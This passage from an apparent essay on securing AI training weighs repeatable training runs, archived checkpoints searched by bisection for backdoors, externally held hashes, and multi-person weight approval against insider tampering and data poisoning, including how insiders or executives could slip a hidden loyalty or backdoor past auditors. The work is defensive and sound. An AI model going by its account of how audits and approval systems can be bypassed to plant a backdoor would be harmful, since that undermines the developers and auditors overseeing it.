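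Repeatability is also expensive for the developer. Donaghy and colleagues put the cost at about five times that of ordinary training, but their comparison leaves out the hashing. Their figures imply nearly seven times with a hash at every step, as in the real run. The gap might be wider on a faster network, because the slow one they used held back ordinary training more than their method. A RAND (2024) report on protecting weights from theft cites $78 million for training GPT-4, which would have been $390 million at five times the cost. Gensyn could afford only about a tenth as much training text as a comparable open model used, and its model scored lower as a result.

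*Hawkeye* puts the extra work of verification on the auditor instead of the developer. Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips round and add, then reproduced their matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. The developer can train at full speed and only has to say which chip it used. But matrix multiplication is most of the work of training, not all of it, and the researchers tested individual multiplications instead of a whole run.

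Repeatable training is the most direct answer to worries about whoever controls training. An insider could no longer add secret data, alter the loss or edit the weights halfway through without causing a mismatch when auditors repeated the run. The insider could still put poisoned examples in the declared dataset, and the run would repeat perfectly. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases. But repeatable training would limit the insider to data poisoning, which leaves evidence in a file that auditors can read. It would also provide the guarantee that Banerjee's proposed test lacks, since auditors could run the dataset through the finished model knowing that the model had been trained on it.

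The method has not yet been applied to the most important models. *OPEN-1B* covers only pretraining, but a secret loyalty may be easier to add after that stage. A frontier company would have to show its data at least to auditors. The software that makes the calculations repeatable is Gensyn's proprietary library, so auditors who rely on it are trusting code from the company they are auditing.

### Keeping old checkpoints

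A cheaper precaution is to keep checkpoints and examine them again as tools improve. The detector for Lazarus edits did not exist before November 2026, but a company that still has its checkpoints from 2025 could run it on them now. This helps against both poisoning and insiders, because an attacker has to hide the change from every tool invented while the files exist. The 2026 backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues would stay hidden even then, but it does not apply to ordinary language models.

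Old checkpoints can also show when a behaviour began. A run like Gensyn's leaves about 810 of them. If a backdoor stays in the model once it appears, an investigator can test the middle checkpoint, discard half of the range and repeat. About ten tests narrow the search to the interval between two checkpoints. The company can then check what data it used and who had access during the hundred training steps in that interval.

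Saving checkpoints can take a lot of storage. At 16 bits per weight, 810 checkpoints of Gensyn's model would take up about 2.6 terabytes. The same number of checkpoints for a model with a trillion weights would take up about 1,600 terabytes, and several times more if auditors also needed the extra numbers that training code uses to resume a run. A company could save fewer checkpoints, but each interval between them would then cover more training steps.

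An insider who controls the archive could replace the old files, so someone outside the company should hold either copies or hashes. Copies are better evidence, but each one gives thieves another place to steal the model from. RAND warns that anyone who obtains a model's weights can abuse it almost without restriction, and reports at least one case in which a leading model leaked irreversibly. Its report deliberately does not cover tampering, and its advice to limit copies of the weights conflicts with the needs of outside auditors.

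Giving the auditor only hashes avoids the risk of theft. The company could not pass off a different file as the original, although it could still delete the original and say it had been lost. An auditor could also hold encrypted copies while a third party kept the key.

### Approval by several people

All of these safeguards depend on someone deciding which data, code and weights to approve. Requiring several people to agree makes it harder for one engineer to secretly make a change, and a company can enforce this rule by setting its servers to reject weights without enough signatures.

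Extra approvers help only if they judge independently. Suppose each of *n* approvers would wrongly accept a malicious change with probability *p*, and there is a probability *q* that a senior executive can make all of them agree. The chance that the change gets through is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ⁿ

If *p* is 10 per cent and nobody can pressure the approvers, three of them reduce the chance to 0.1 per cent. If *q* is 5 per cent, the chance is about 5.1 per cent with three approvers and still 5 per cent with ten.

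Whoever controls the approval system may be able to bypass it without anyone else's approval. The intruder at LiteLLM could use an owner's token to switch off the project's release restrictions, and a company's leaders can openly order the same change. SLSA makes a similar point about shared build systems, where developers no longer have to trust one another but all have to trust whoever controls the system.

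IAPS recommends access controls, logs that nobody can alter, and programmes for detecting insider threats. These would probably work better against an engineer than against a chief executive, since the people who run such programmes usually report to the company's leaders. IAPS also wants US intelligence agencies to test AI companies' security. The company couldn't dismiss these testers, but they would not remove the problem if the government itself wanted a loyal model.

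A company could go further and require one of the signatures to come from an outside auditor. Companies that update their models every few weeks are likely to resist this, because it would slow releases and let an outsider block them. The auditor would also need access to the training data and a way to repeat the training run. Without these, the auditor could judge a change only by the company's own description of it.
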